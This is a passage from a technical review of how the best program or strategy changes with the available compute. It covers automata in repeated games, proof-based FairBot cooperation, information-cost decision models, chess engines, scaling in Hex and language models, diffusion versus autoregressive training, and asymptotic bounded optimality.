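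The larger automaton works by trial and error. It guesses slightly more than k of its opponent's moves in advance and plays to match them. An opponent with k states must have returned to an earlier state by then, so if the guess was right, the larger automaton can often repeat the same loop of moves forever. If the guess was wrong, it tries another. A random guess of k moves is right about once in 2^k attempts, or about once in a million for an opponent with 20 states, and each attempt requires its own states.

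The payoff does not jump at 2^k, however. Neyman and Spencer prove that with about 1.999^k states the larger automaton already does almost as well as a player who sees every move in advance. It can accept a guess that is wrong in a small share of rounds, and such guesses are easier to find. Neyman had earlier conjectured that the payoff varies continuously with (log m)/k, except perhaps at one value. The new result rules out a jump at full prediction, but one could still occur at a smaller size.

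There are two objections to applying these results to real programs. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that automata usually cooperate because the pattern of play uses up their memory, and that any noise breaks such a pattern. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of 20-move business cards will contain an error, and one error is enough to end cooperation for good. The other objection is that the results depend on the type of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a device that adds up weighted inputs and responds according to whether the sum exceeds a set value. Some strategies suit one machine and not the other, so neither machine's set of strategies contains the other's. Near-total cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the machines' complexity meets a certain condition,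 but a threshold measured in automaton states does not convert directly into a perceptron size.

### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

More computing power can also make cooperation possible. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, between programs that can read each other's source code. His main example, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one within its budget of k characters, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

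Suppose FairBot meets a program that always cooperates. The proof that this program cooperates is very short, but if k is less than the proof's length, FairBot fails to find it and defects. The cooperative program then earns 0, whereas a program that always defects would earn 1. Once k is large enough for FairBot to find the proof, the cooperative program earns 2 and the defecting one still earns 1, so the better reply to FairBot changes from defecting to cooperating.

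Two FairBots with the same k defect against each other when k is small, but they cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, however large k is. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

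The explanation is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If p has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. Anyone can verify this from FairBot's code, so the theorem's condition seems to hold. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, and FairBot can only use proofs of at most k characters.

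Critch therefore proves a version that keeps track of length. He constructs the self-referential sentence "if this sentence has a short proof, then the FairBots cooperate". Suppose it has a short proof. The formal system can check that proof, and so can also prove that the proof exists. Combining the sentence's proof with the proof that a short one exists gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate. If this combined proof fits within k characters, each FairBot finds it and cooperates. So if the sentence has a short proof, the FairBots cooperate, which is the sentence itself. This argument therefore proves the sentence.

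It remains to show that the proof is short enough to fit within the budget. The general argument has the same length for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds a number of characters roughly proportional to the number of digits in k. The budget grows much faster than its number of digits, so the whole proof fits once the budget is large enough.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the shortest proof takes 10,000 characters plus 20 for each binary digit of k. Numbers around 10,000 have 14 binary digits, so the proof takes 10,280 characters. Two FairBots with k = 10,000 defect and earn 1 point each. With k = 11,000, a budget 10% larger, they cooperate and earn 2 each. Critch proves that there is a threshold above which FairBots always cooperate, but doesn't calculate it. The theorem also leaves open whether they switch between cooperating and defecting several times below that threshold.

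Nobody has replaced either program here. The same code behaves differently with a larger budget, and its payoff jumps at the same point.

The result extends to programs with different code. An earlier proposal by Moshe Tennenholtz used a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy would end cooperation. Critch instead considers any two programs that always cooperate if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Each must allow proofs of up to k characters, plus an extra length that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If both budgets exceed a common threshold, the programs cooperate, even if one budget is much larger than the other. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation if only one budget exceeds the threshold.

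If FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whatever the budget, because no proof of that program's cooperation can exist. This safety property therefore carries over from small k to large k, although the consistent mutual defection of two FairBots at small k does not.

The proof length k is a poor measure of running time. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 10^30 texts of 100 characters. A FairBot that tried every proof in turn could not finish the search on any real computer if the proof took thousands of characters. Better search methods might find the proof sooner, but the theorem does not address running time. It also assumes that each program has access to the code its opponent will run.

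### Decision-makers who pay for information

An agent with little capacity to process information may do best to treat different situations alike. In *Bounded rationality, abstraction and hierarchical decision-making*, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) show how such abstractions form and how they depend on the penalty for processing information.

A quiz shows pictures of twelve equally common animals. The animals fall into six categories of two, and the categories pair up into three classes: mammals, reptiles and amphibians. Naming the animal earns $1, naming only its category $0.80, and naming only its class $0.60. One bit of information can halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so telling all twelve animals apart takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A player with 2.6 bits can distinguish only the six categories. Naming the category then earns $0.80, while guessing between its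 two animals earns $0.50 on average. With 1.6 bits, the player can distinguish only the three classes. Naming the class then earns $0.60, compared with an average of $0.40 for guessing a category and $0.25 for guessing an animal.

The player's answers change abruptly at 2.6 and 3.6 bits if the limit applies to each picture separately, but they can change gradually if it applies only to the average across pictures. For example, a player with an average of 2.6 bits could give the animal's name half the time, using 3.6 bits, and its class the other half, using 1.6. This also earns $0.80 on average, and the player can name the animal a little more often as the average limit rises.

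Most models of this kind charge for average information. The agent chooses how likely it is to take each action in each situation, so as to maximise

expected utility − price × I(situation; action)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the action reveals about the situation. In the best policy, the probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

P(a) · 2^(U(s, a)/price)

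where P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall and U(s, a) is its utility. When information is expensive, the agent mostly follows its habits. When it is cheap, the agent responds to the situation.

For example, suppose an inspector accepts or rejects machine parts, 80% of which are sound, and each correct decision is worth 1. The formula gives these results.

| Price per bit | Parts rejected | Faulty parts caught | Correct decisions |
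|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 3.6% | 15% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 7.1% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

At any price of 0.50 or more, the best inspector accepts every part without looking. As soon as the price drops below 0.50, inspection begins, and the share of rejected parts rises smoothly from zero as the price falls further. A 10% fall in price, from 0.50 to 0.45, changes the decision on fewer than 4% of parts.

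The change is smooth because these policies, unlike most programs, can be mixed. An inspector can follow one policy some of the time and another the rest of the time, and the mixture never uses more information than the two policies use on average.

The number of different actions can still change abruptly. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim, Matějka and Sims, 2019) studies agents who may choose any value in a continuous range, such as an investor dividing a portfolio. When their information is limited, the best policy often uses only a few separate values.

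The first switch point can be calculated exactly for an agent that has to match a target equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent loses the square of its error, plus a fixed penalty for each bit of information it uses. While the penalty is above about 0.116 per bit (exactly 2 ln 2 times the target's variance, which is 1/12), the best policy is always to choose 0.5. Just below that value, the best policy uses two settings, one slightly lower than 0.5 and one slightly higher, which move apart as the penalty falls. The number of settings doubles at the switch point, but a tester who measured only how far the agent's choices had moved would see almost no change.

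### People who economise on thought

Resource-rational models treat human thinking as bounded-optimal and ask which strategies people would then use.

In a simple version, a person chooses between two options by recalling similar cases. Each case independently points to the right option with probability 0.7, and the person follows the majority. Recalling more cases improves accuracy but takes time. The table gives the value of the time spent on each case as a share of the reward for a correct choice. It omits even numbers of cases because adding a second or fourth case can produce a tie and does not improve accuracy on average.

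| Cases recalled | Accuracy | Best when each case costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 0.20 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.042 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.026 to 0.042 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.019 to 0.026 |

A single case is best over almost a fivefold range of costs. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014) similarly concluded, for a wider range of decisions, that the best strategy often uses very few samples when thinking takes time that a person could spend on further choices. The best strategy changes in moderate steps. At a cost of 0.042, recalling one case is as good as recalling three, and a person who recalls the two further cases reverses the initial choice in 21% of decisions.

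Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) studied a related question in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* Having more systems allows a better match between effort and task, but choosing among them also takes effort. In both a choice between two alternatives and a planning task, the best number of systems depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose among the systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, which is how psychologists often describe the mind.

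The recall example shows how a second system can become worthwhile. Suppose recalling each case reduces the payoff by 0.05, and half of decisions are worth 1 and half are worth 4. A person with one system does best by recalling five cases for every decision, for an average payoff of 2.5 × 0.837 − 0.25 = 1.84. With two systems, the best plan is to recall one case for a minor decision and nine for a major one. The payoff is then 0.65 on minor decisions and 3.15 on major ones, or 1.90 on average. Two systems are therefore better if choosing between them reduces the payoff by less than 0.06 per decision.

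At that cost, the two arrangements earn the same. Adding the second system raises accuracy on major decisions from 84% to 90% but lowers accuracy on minor ones from 84% to 70%. Someone who tested only minor decisions would conclude that the person had become worse at deciding, even though their average score had not changed. A drop in the cost of choosing from slightly above 0.06 to slightly below it is enough to cause this change.

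Deadlines also affect which strategy is best. Suppose a person is choosing among five job offers, each described by four features, such as pay and location. The thorough method weighs every feature of every offer, which means reading 20 facts. A rough method compares the offers on the most important feature alone, which means reading five. If there is time to read only ten facts, the thorough method covers two and a half offers, while the rough one covers all five. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, simulated choices of this kind. Under time limits, several rough methods were more accurate than the thorough method cut short, although no rough method did well in all conditions. The researchers also ran two experiments that recorded which information people looked at. Under time pressure, people generally behaved in the way that had been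 efficient in the simulation.

This kind of experiment is useful because the researcher controls the deadline. The mental effort of recalling a case or choosing a system is harder to measure, and researchers often have to infer it from the behaviour they want to explain. A model that treats this effort as an adjustable parameter can fit many patterns after the fact, so it is more convincing if it predicts in advance how strategies will change when the time limit or the stakes are altered.

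### Which changes are sharp?

| Model | Budget | Change in the best or equilibrium strategy | How abrupt | Main idealisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 rounds | Automaton states | Tit-for-tat stops being an equilibrium | Abrupt, at 100 states | No errors, and only a few bits of memory |
| Matching pennies | States of the larger automaton | Random play gives way to prediction | Gradual near 2^k states | A game that never ends |
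| FairBots | Length of proof | Both start to cooperate | Abrupt, at an unknown length | Accurate source code and free search time |
| Inspector | Price of information | Inspection begins | Exact start, then gradual | Policies that blend at no cost |
| Recalling cases | Cost of thought | More cases, or a second system | Steps of moderate size | Known costs and a short list of strategies |

The strategy changes sharply in models where a partial version of it does not work. An automaton either has enough states to reach round 100 or it does not, and a proof is useless unless it fits within the limit. Inspection grows gradually because the inspector can acquire a small amount of information and use it for a few parts. Real programs have some features of both kinds of model, since a chess engine can search slightly deeper but cannot use half of a new algorithm.

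In the stopping game and between FairBots, one player's move depends on what the other can do, so a small change in budget at the threshold alters both players' behaviour at once and changes the payoff sharply. Two value curves crossing would not be enough to cause such a jump in payoff. A designer who optimises one agent against fixed opponents would not find these thresholds.

The largest changes in strategy occur in the models that are hardest to apply to real machines. Any real computer can easily exceed a 100-state limit, and the FairBot threshold has no known value. The information and recall models have exact switch points that are easier to relate to measurable resource use, but the changes in strategy are smaller in the examples here. None of these calculations shows how often a large program on ordinary hardware reaches a sharp switch point.

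## Do the best real programs change with the compute available?

Nobody knows the bounded-optimal program for chess, or for any other task as complex. Researchers can only compare programs that people have written or trained. If one program wins on a small budget and another on a large one, a designer choosing between them should switch as the budget grows, but an unwritten third program might beat both at every budget. Even a program that wins every test may lose to an unwritten one at some budget.

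A new program often replaces an old one as hardware improves, but it might have performed better on the old hardware too if anyone had thought of it earlier. To show that extra compute explains the change, a tester has to run both programs at both budgets and find that the old program does better at the old budget and the new one does better at the new budget.

### Chess engines on equal hardware

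In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two designs for a chess program. A full-width program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while a selective program examines only the promising moves and follows them further. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each player give about a billion possible lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would take more than 16 minutes to choose a move, and Shannon preferred the selective design.

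Early programmers mostly agreed. Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program considered seven moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead, so it examined about 2,400 positions, which took about eight minutes. A full-width search to the same depth would have examined 810,000 positions and taken 45 hours at the same speed.

In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University replaced their selective program with a full-width one, Chess 4.0, which won that year's American computer championship. Faster computers and a better search method both helped. Alpha-beta search stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If the program examines the best moves first, a search six turns deep examines about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million and returns the same move. Slate and Atkin used the results of shallow searches to order the moves for deeper ones.

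Selective search returned in the 1990s in a different form. Bernstein's program discarded moves by fixed rules, whereas modern engines usually run a shallow search on a move before skipping a deeper one. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, also learned to score positions with a neural network by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won their match, although it ran on specialised chips. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network for scoring positions that runs on ordinary processors.

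Tests of newer engines at old budgets suggest that much of this apparent series of switch points reflects the late discovery of programs that would have worked on earlier hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online essay, imitates slower computers by giving Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, less and less time. With 17.5 million positions a move, its rating was 3302. Cutting that budget sixteenfold lowered the rating by 97 points, the next sixteenfold cut lowered it by 403, and the one after that by 899. The essay's author estimates that the engine would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, whereas actual home programs reached that level only around 2006. The estimate combines ratings from several lists, and some of the matches behind it lasted only 100 games, too few to measure small differences.

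Engines can also be compared at the same present-day budget. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, a forum post, quotes ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, whose volunteers test engines under standard conditions. With four processor threads and 40 moves in 15 minutes, Stockfish 1.9.1 was rated 3148 and Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3644, a 496-point lead that gives the newer engine an expected score of about 95%. In another test, Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, beat Shredder 10, from 2006, by 5–1 while running on a smartphone about 50 times slower than Shredder's desktop computer. Six games is a small sample, but the result gives no sign that the older engine is better suited to small budgets.

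The one claim of a real crossover comes from Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo. Posting as lkaufman in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* in 2020, he wrote that Komodo becomes stronger than Stockfish when the search is less than about ten turns deep. He argued that Komodo would therefore be the best engine on a 1980s processor at a short enough time limit, but he gave no match results and did not know what that limit would be.

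Such crossovers are plausible because engines gain different amounts from extra time. According to comments on the Stockfish 8 essay, each doubling of the budget gained the engine Houdini 3 at least 70 points up to about 4 million positions a move, but Stockfish 8 gained that much only up to about 1 million. One commenter thought that nobody optimises engines for very small budgets. A designer who did might find a program that plays better on an old computer than any engine in these tests.

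### When deeper search makes play worse

In the early 1980s Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied invented games in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions. This effect, called *game-tree pathology*, concerns running the same program with a larger compute budget.

Suppose a game offers two moves at every turn, every position is either won or lost for the player about to move, and the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. About 62% of positions are won, the only share that stays the same at every depth of such a game. The program's quick evaluation mislabels 10% of positions. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that looks one turn ahead must label both of them correctly to identify the loss, so its error on lost positions rises from 10% to 19%. Its error on won positions falls to 7%, because finding one good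 move is enough. Overall, the program misjudges 10% of positions without looking ahead, 11.7% when it looks one turn ahead, 14.1% at two turns and 16.0% at three.

Chess players benefit from looking ahead, mainly because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues that reconciled earlier explanations of why searching deeper sometimes leads to worse moves. This pathology was worst when each turn offered many moves, nearby positions had unrelated values, and the evaluation could give only a few different scores. It was uncommon in real games, but it occurred in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah.

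Whether deeper search improves decisions can depend as much on the evaluation function as on the game. Abramson (2013) ran the same search with two evaluation functions in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985. Deeper search made decisions worse with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but not with the one that also recognised wins higher up.

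Nguyen and Ramanujan extended the question to Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, which spends more of its effort on moves that have done well so far. They found pathology in a range of invented games. They also proved that it can occur even with a perfect evaluation, if every wrong move loses and the program spreads its effort widely enough. For the proof to apply to a search of 1,000 positions, the constant that controls this spreading must be at least 8,500, while programmers usually choose a value near 1. In 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a best move would change the winner, according to a deep Stockfish search.

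Hidden information can cause similar trouble. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) concludes that a Pokémon battle program played worse when it looked too many turns ahead. Each extra turn required more guesses about the opponent's choices, hidden attributes and chance events.

Re-optimising for the larger budget avoids all these losses, because a program that stops at the old depth is still available. Pathology is a reason to worry about giving an old program more time, but it does not imply that the best program for a larger budget searches less.

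### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training compute can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and played these against each other.

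On the 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position. If Jones's exchange rate holds exactly, a developer who wants a fixed playing strength can minimize total compute by using about 54% of it for training and 46% for all the searches the agent will ever make. An agent that will make 100 times as many moves should get about 8 times as much training and do about one-twelfth as much search per move. The best combination of training and search per move therefore changes gradually until the search reaches a single position.

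Playing strength rose smoothly with compute in Jones's Hex experiment, without the jump he had wondered might come at some budget where an agent gained an important insight. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones cautioned that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. All his agents also came from one family, so the experiment could not show one design overtaking another.

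*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two designs for playing Hex on a 13×13 board: a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and scoring rules developed with the help of language models. More search helped one design much more than the other. With search added to both, the scoring rules won every game against the neural network at every search budget tested, so the stronger design did not change with the budget. Both designs lost every game to KataHex, a specialised neural engine, so the result is not evidence against learned evaluation in general.

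### Sampling, search and model size in language models

A language model's owner can use inference compute for one long answer, many separate attempts, revisions of an attempt, or a search through partial solutions guided by a scoring model. The owner can also choose a larger model and run it fewer times. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose both model size and strategy for a given inference budget, using mathematics questions. They proposed a tree search, REBASE, that got better results for its compute than the usual sampling methods and Monte Carlo tree search.

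In this invented example, the best model size depends on the compute budget. A small model uses 1 unit of compute per attempt. It cannot solve 30% of problems and solves each of the others with probability 0.1 per attempt. A large model uses 10 units per attempt. It cannot solve 10% of problems and solves each of the others with probability 0.4 per attempt. A checker recognises any correct answer.

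| Inference budget | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 46% | 36% |
| 20 units | 61% | 58% |
| 30 units | 67% | 71% |

The small model scores best with budgets up to 29 units, and the large one scores best from 30. The best score rises by only about four percentage points at the switch, but the system changes from 29 quick attempts to three that each use much more compute.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which strategies work best at small and large compute budgets. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that, on mathematics problems, beam search, a guided search method, beat repeated sampling at small budgets, but sampling often did better at larger ones. Successive revisions worked best on easy questions, and a mixture of revisions and separate attempts worked best on harder ones. With extra inference compute, a small model could outperform one about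 14 times larger if the small model already had some success on the problems.

*Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) reports nearly the opposite order. Sampling used compute more efficiently than search, but sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one tended to stop improving at larger budgets. The two studies used different models, scoring systems and search methods, any of which could move or reverse a crossover. Scoring errors are a likely cause in both cases, since a larger search has more chances to find a wrong answer with a high score.

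Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which combines some of these strategies in one program. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching from a conventional model to a reasoning model improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, but required substantially more compute at inference. Their estimate is an average and doesn't identify the inference budget at which reasoning becomes worthwhile.

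### Learning algorithms at different scales

The ranking of training methods can also change as training compute grows. Researchers usually compare methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, and measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms had made training about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years. They credited a sevenfold gain to the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

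Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether a single figure of this kind makes sense. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries a running summary forward. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With C for training compute and 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, the fitted curves were

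Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer had lower loss than the LSTM throughout the tested range, and its advantage grew with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be better. But that is a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit, and changing the difference between the curves' exponents by 0.001 moves the crossing point about threefold.

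Gundlach and colleagues also compared two recipes for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. The older recipe, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, puts most of any extra compute into model size. The Chinchilla recipe of 2022 increases both at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the older recipe needs 2.6 times as much compute as Chinchilla for the same performance at 10^16 FLOP, almost the same amount at 10^19, and 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. They assume that Chinchilla is optimal at every scale, so their formula can't show the older recipe doing better. A developer who compared the two at 10^19 FLOP would have had little reason to prefer either.

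Most other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better activation functions, helped about equally at every scale. They attribute 88% of the total gain by 2023, measured in logarithms, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. They extrapolated this from very small models. Their estimate of the total gain, 3,360-fold, would fall to 485-fold if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller than measured, and rise to 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. More careful tuning of large LSTMs might also narrow the gap between them and Transformers.

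### Diffusion against autoregressive models

The best-measured crossover in language modelling depends on data as well as compute. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and generates text by filling in blanks over several passes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 models of each kind trained on small collections of text, repeating the data up to 800 times.

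When trained on 100 million unique tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes through the text and then began to memorise it. The diffusion models learned more slowly but reached 3.55 after 500 passes. A formula fitted to these results gives the training compute above which diffusion models reach a lower loss than autoregressive ones.

| Different tokens available | Crossover (FLOP) |
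|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| 50 million | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10^19 |
| 500 million | 1.6 × 10^21 |

Doubling the data multiplies the crossover budget by about 4.5. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives roughly 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than any developer has used, but that is 100,000 times as much data as the largest collection used to fit the formula.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern in larger models. The crossover came later with more or better data and earlier with larger models. They also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on programming tests.

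Both teams may have given the autoregressive models a poor training recipe for repeated data. Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, makes memorising harder. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million different tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a lower loss than the autoregressive model (3.60 against 3.88). With much stronger weight decay, the autoregressive model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on its true loss, so this small difference does not show which is better. An earlier reply, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), also concluded that autoregressive models could match diffusion if trained with weight decay and random dropout.

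Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to autoregressive training helped but did not close the gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from two kinds of random masking. Neither result rules out a benefit from the much stronger weight decay that Xu and colleagues used. The crossover seems to have occurred partly because the autoregressive recipe was tuned for fresh data. Re-optimising that recipe for repeated data removed most of diffusion's lead, so any switch point measured between two fixed designs may move when one of them is re-optimised.

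When fresh data is plentiful, nobody has reported diffusion models overtaking autoregressive ones. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) found that diffusion models needed 14 to 27 times the training compute of autoregressive ones, and that the losses fell at similar rates. Wang, He and colleagues narrowed this gap in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026) by measuring the loss exactly and training models that write in short blocks, using diffusion only within each block. At 10^20 FLOP, these models needed 7.8 times the compute of autoregressive ones with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times with blocks of four, compared with 12.8 times for ordinary masked diffusion. Their fitted curves for ordinary masked diffusion and autoregressive models would not meet until about 10^37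 FLOP, which is much too far from the data to be a prediction.

Counting inference compute as well as training compute can change which model is best. Wang and colleagues cite diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones at similar accuracy. Suppose a diffusion model takes 7.8 times as much compute to train as an autoregressive one, but 2.5 times less to run. The diffusion model uses less compute overall once running the autoregressive model would take more than about 11 times its training compute. The speed and training figures come from different models, so this break-even point is only a rough guide.

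The two kinds of model can behave very differently. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares one model of each kind in a small experiment, with both trained on the same data for the same number of steps. In 1,000 texts from each model, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3% of the autoregressive model's, although the diffusion model wrote less fluently. A developer who switched from one kind to the other at the point where their losses crossed could find that the variety of the text changed suddenly.

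## What does asymptotic bounded optimality guarantee on a faster machine?

A program is not bounded-optimal if rewriting one line would make it run slightly faster and win a few more games. Russell and Subramanian feared that such a strict standard would allow few interesting general results, so they proposed a weaker one, *asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO). A program is ABO if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine.

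Asymptotic bounded optimality is based on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. In big-O notation, an algorithm takes O(n²) time if its running time is at most a fixed multiple of n² for every input whose size n is above some threshold. Constant factors don't count. For a list of a million entries, n² is about 50,000 times n log₂ n, so a sorting method that takes n log₂ n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps, even if each of its steps takes ten times as long. Ignoring constant factors also means that a result still holds on different hardware.

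### The two definitions

The worst-case definition applies to tasks of unlimited size. Let n measure the complexity of the environment, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. Let W(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l earns on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then l is ABO on M if there are a factor k and a size n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

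W(l, kM, n) ≥ W(l′, M, n)

The average-case definition uses expected value and needs no minimum size. The program l is ABO on M if there is a factor k such that, for every rival l′,

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E)

In both definitions, the same k must work for every program l is compared with, and only l runs on the faster machine. The factor k can multiply memory instead of speed. The average-case condition holds whenever some speed-up raises l's value to V*(M), the best value available on the old machine. It doesn't constrain how l compares with other programs on the new machine.

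Russell and Subramanian prove that, for tasks where value depends only on how soon a correct answer arrives, a program is worst-case ABO exactly when it is optimal in the big-O sense.

The definitions set no upper limit on k, although Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with an ABO program "unless k were enormous". A chess program that searches every position to the end might qualify as ABO with a k of about 10^50. An essay on the history of AI, *2006* (2007), describes a similar difficulty with a general problem solver that is almost as fast as the fastest solver for any class of problems, apart from a fixed amount of extra time. That extra time may be too long for practical use.

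### A program for any deadline

A program that is ABO for one deadline may not be ABO for another, and designers often don't know the deadline. Russell and Subramanian therefore construct a *universal* program, which is ABO for every value function in a family. These functions rank actions in the same order and differ only in how delay affects value.

The designer starts with a deadline too short for any useful program to meet, then doubles it repeatedly, finding an ABO program for each deadline, including the first. The universal program runs these programs in order. When a signal marks the actual deadline, the universal program acts on the best answer it has finished.

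Russell and Subramanian apply this to the three rules from the earlier examples, starting with a deadline of 1 second. The resulting sequence begins with an empty entry, followed by r1, r1 and r3.

| Deadline | Best program for it | Finishes on M | Finishes on 4M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | nothing | at once | at once |
| 2 seconds | quick rule (r1) | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | quick rule (r1) | 4 seconds | 1 second |
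| 8 seconds | slow rule (r3) | 11 seconds | 2.75 seconds |

The middle rule never appears, because it takes too long for the 4-second deadline and the slow rule is better for the 8-second one.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. On M, the universal program scores 0.16 and the best program scores 0.25. On 4M, the universal program scores 0.55, which is more than any program can score on M. It needs a speed-up of only 1.31 to match the 0.25. But it is not the best program for 4M, because the slow rule alone scores 0.58 there.

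### Why the factor is four

The factor of four covers the worst case, in which each program uses all the time up to its deadline. The runs then last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the fourth ends after 15 seconds. If the interruption comes just before that, the longest finished run is the 4-second one. A program built for that deadline could have used nearly 15 seconds, almost 3.75 times as long. If the interruption comes just before the fifth run ends, the ratio is almost 31/8, or 3.875, and it approaches 4 with later runs. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has therefore always finished a run with at least as much computation as a program built for the deadline could have done on the old machine.

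*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits the method to Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein, who published it in 1991 as a way to make *contract algorithms* interruptible. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped early.

Doubling is the best choice of growth rate. If each run is a times as long as the one before, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the necessary speed-up as

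a²/(a − 1)

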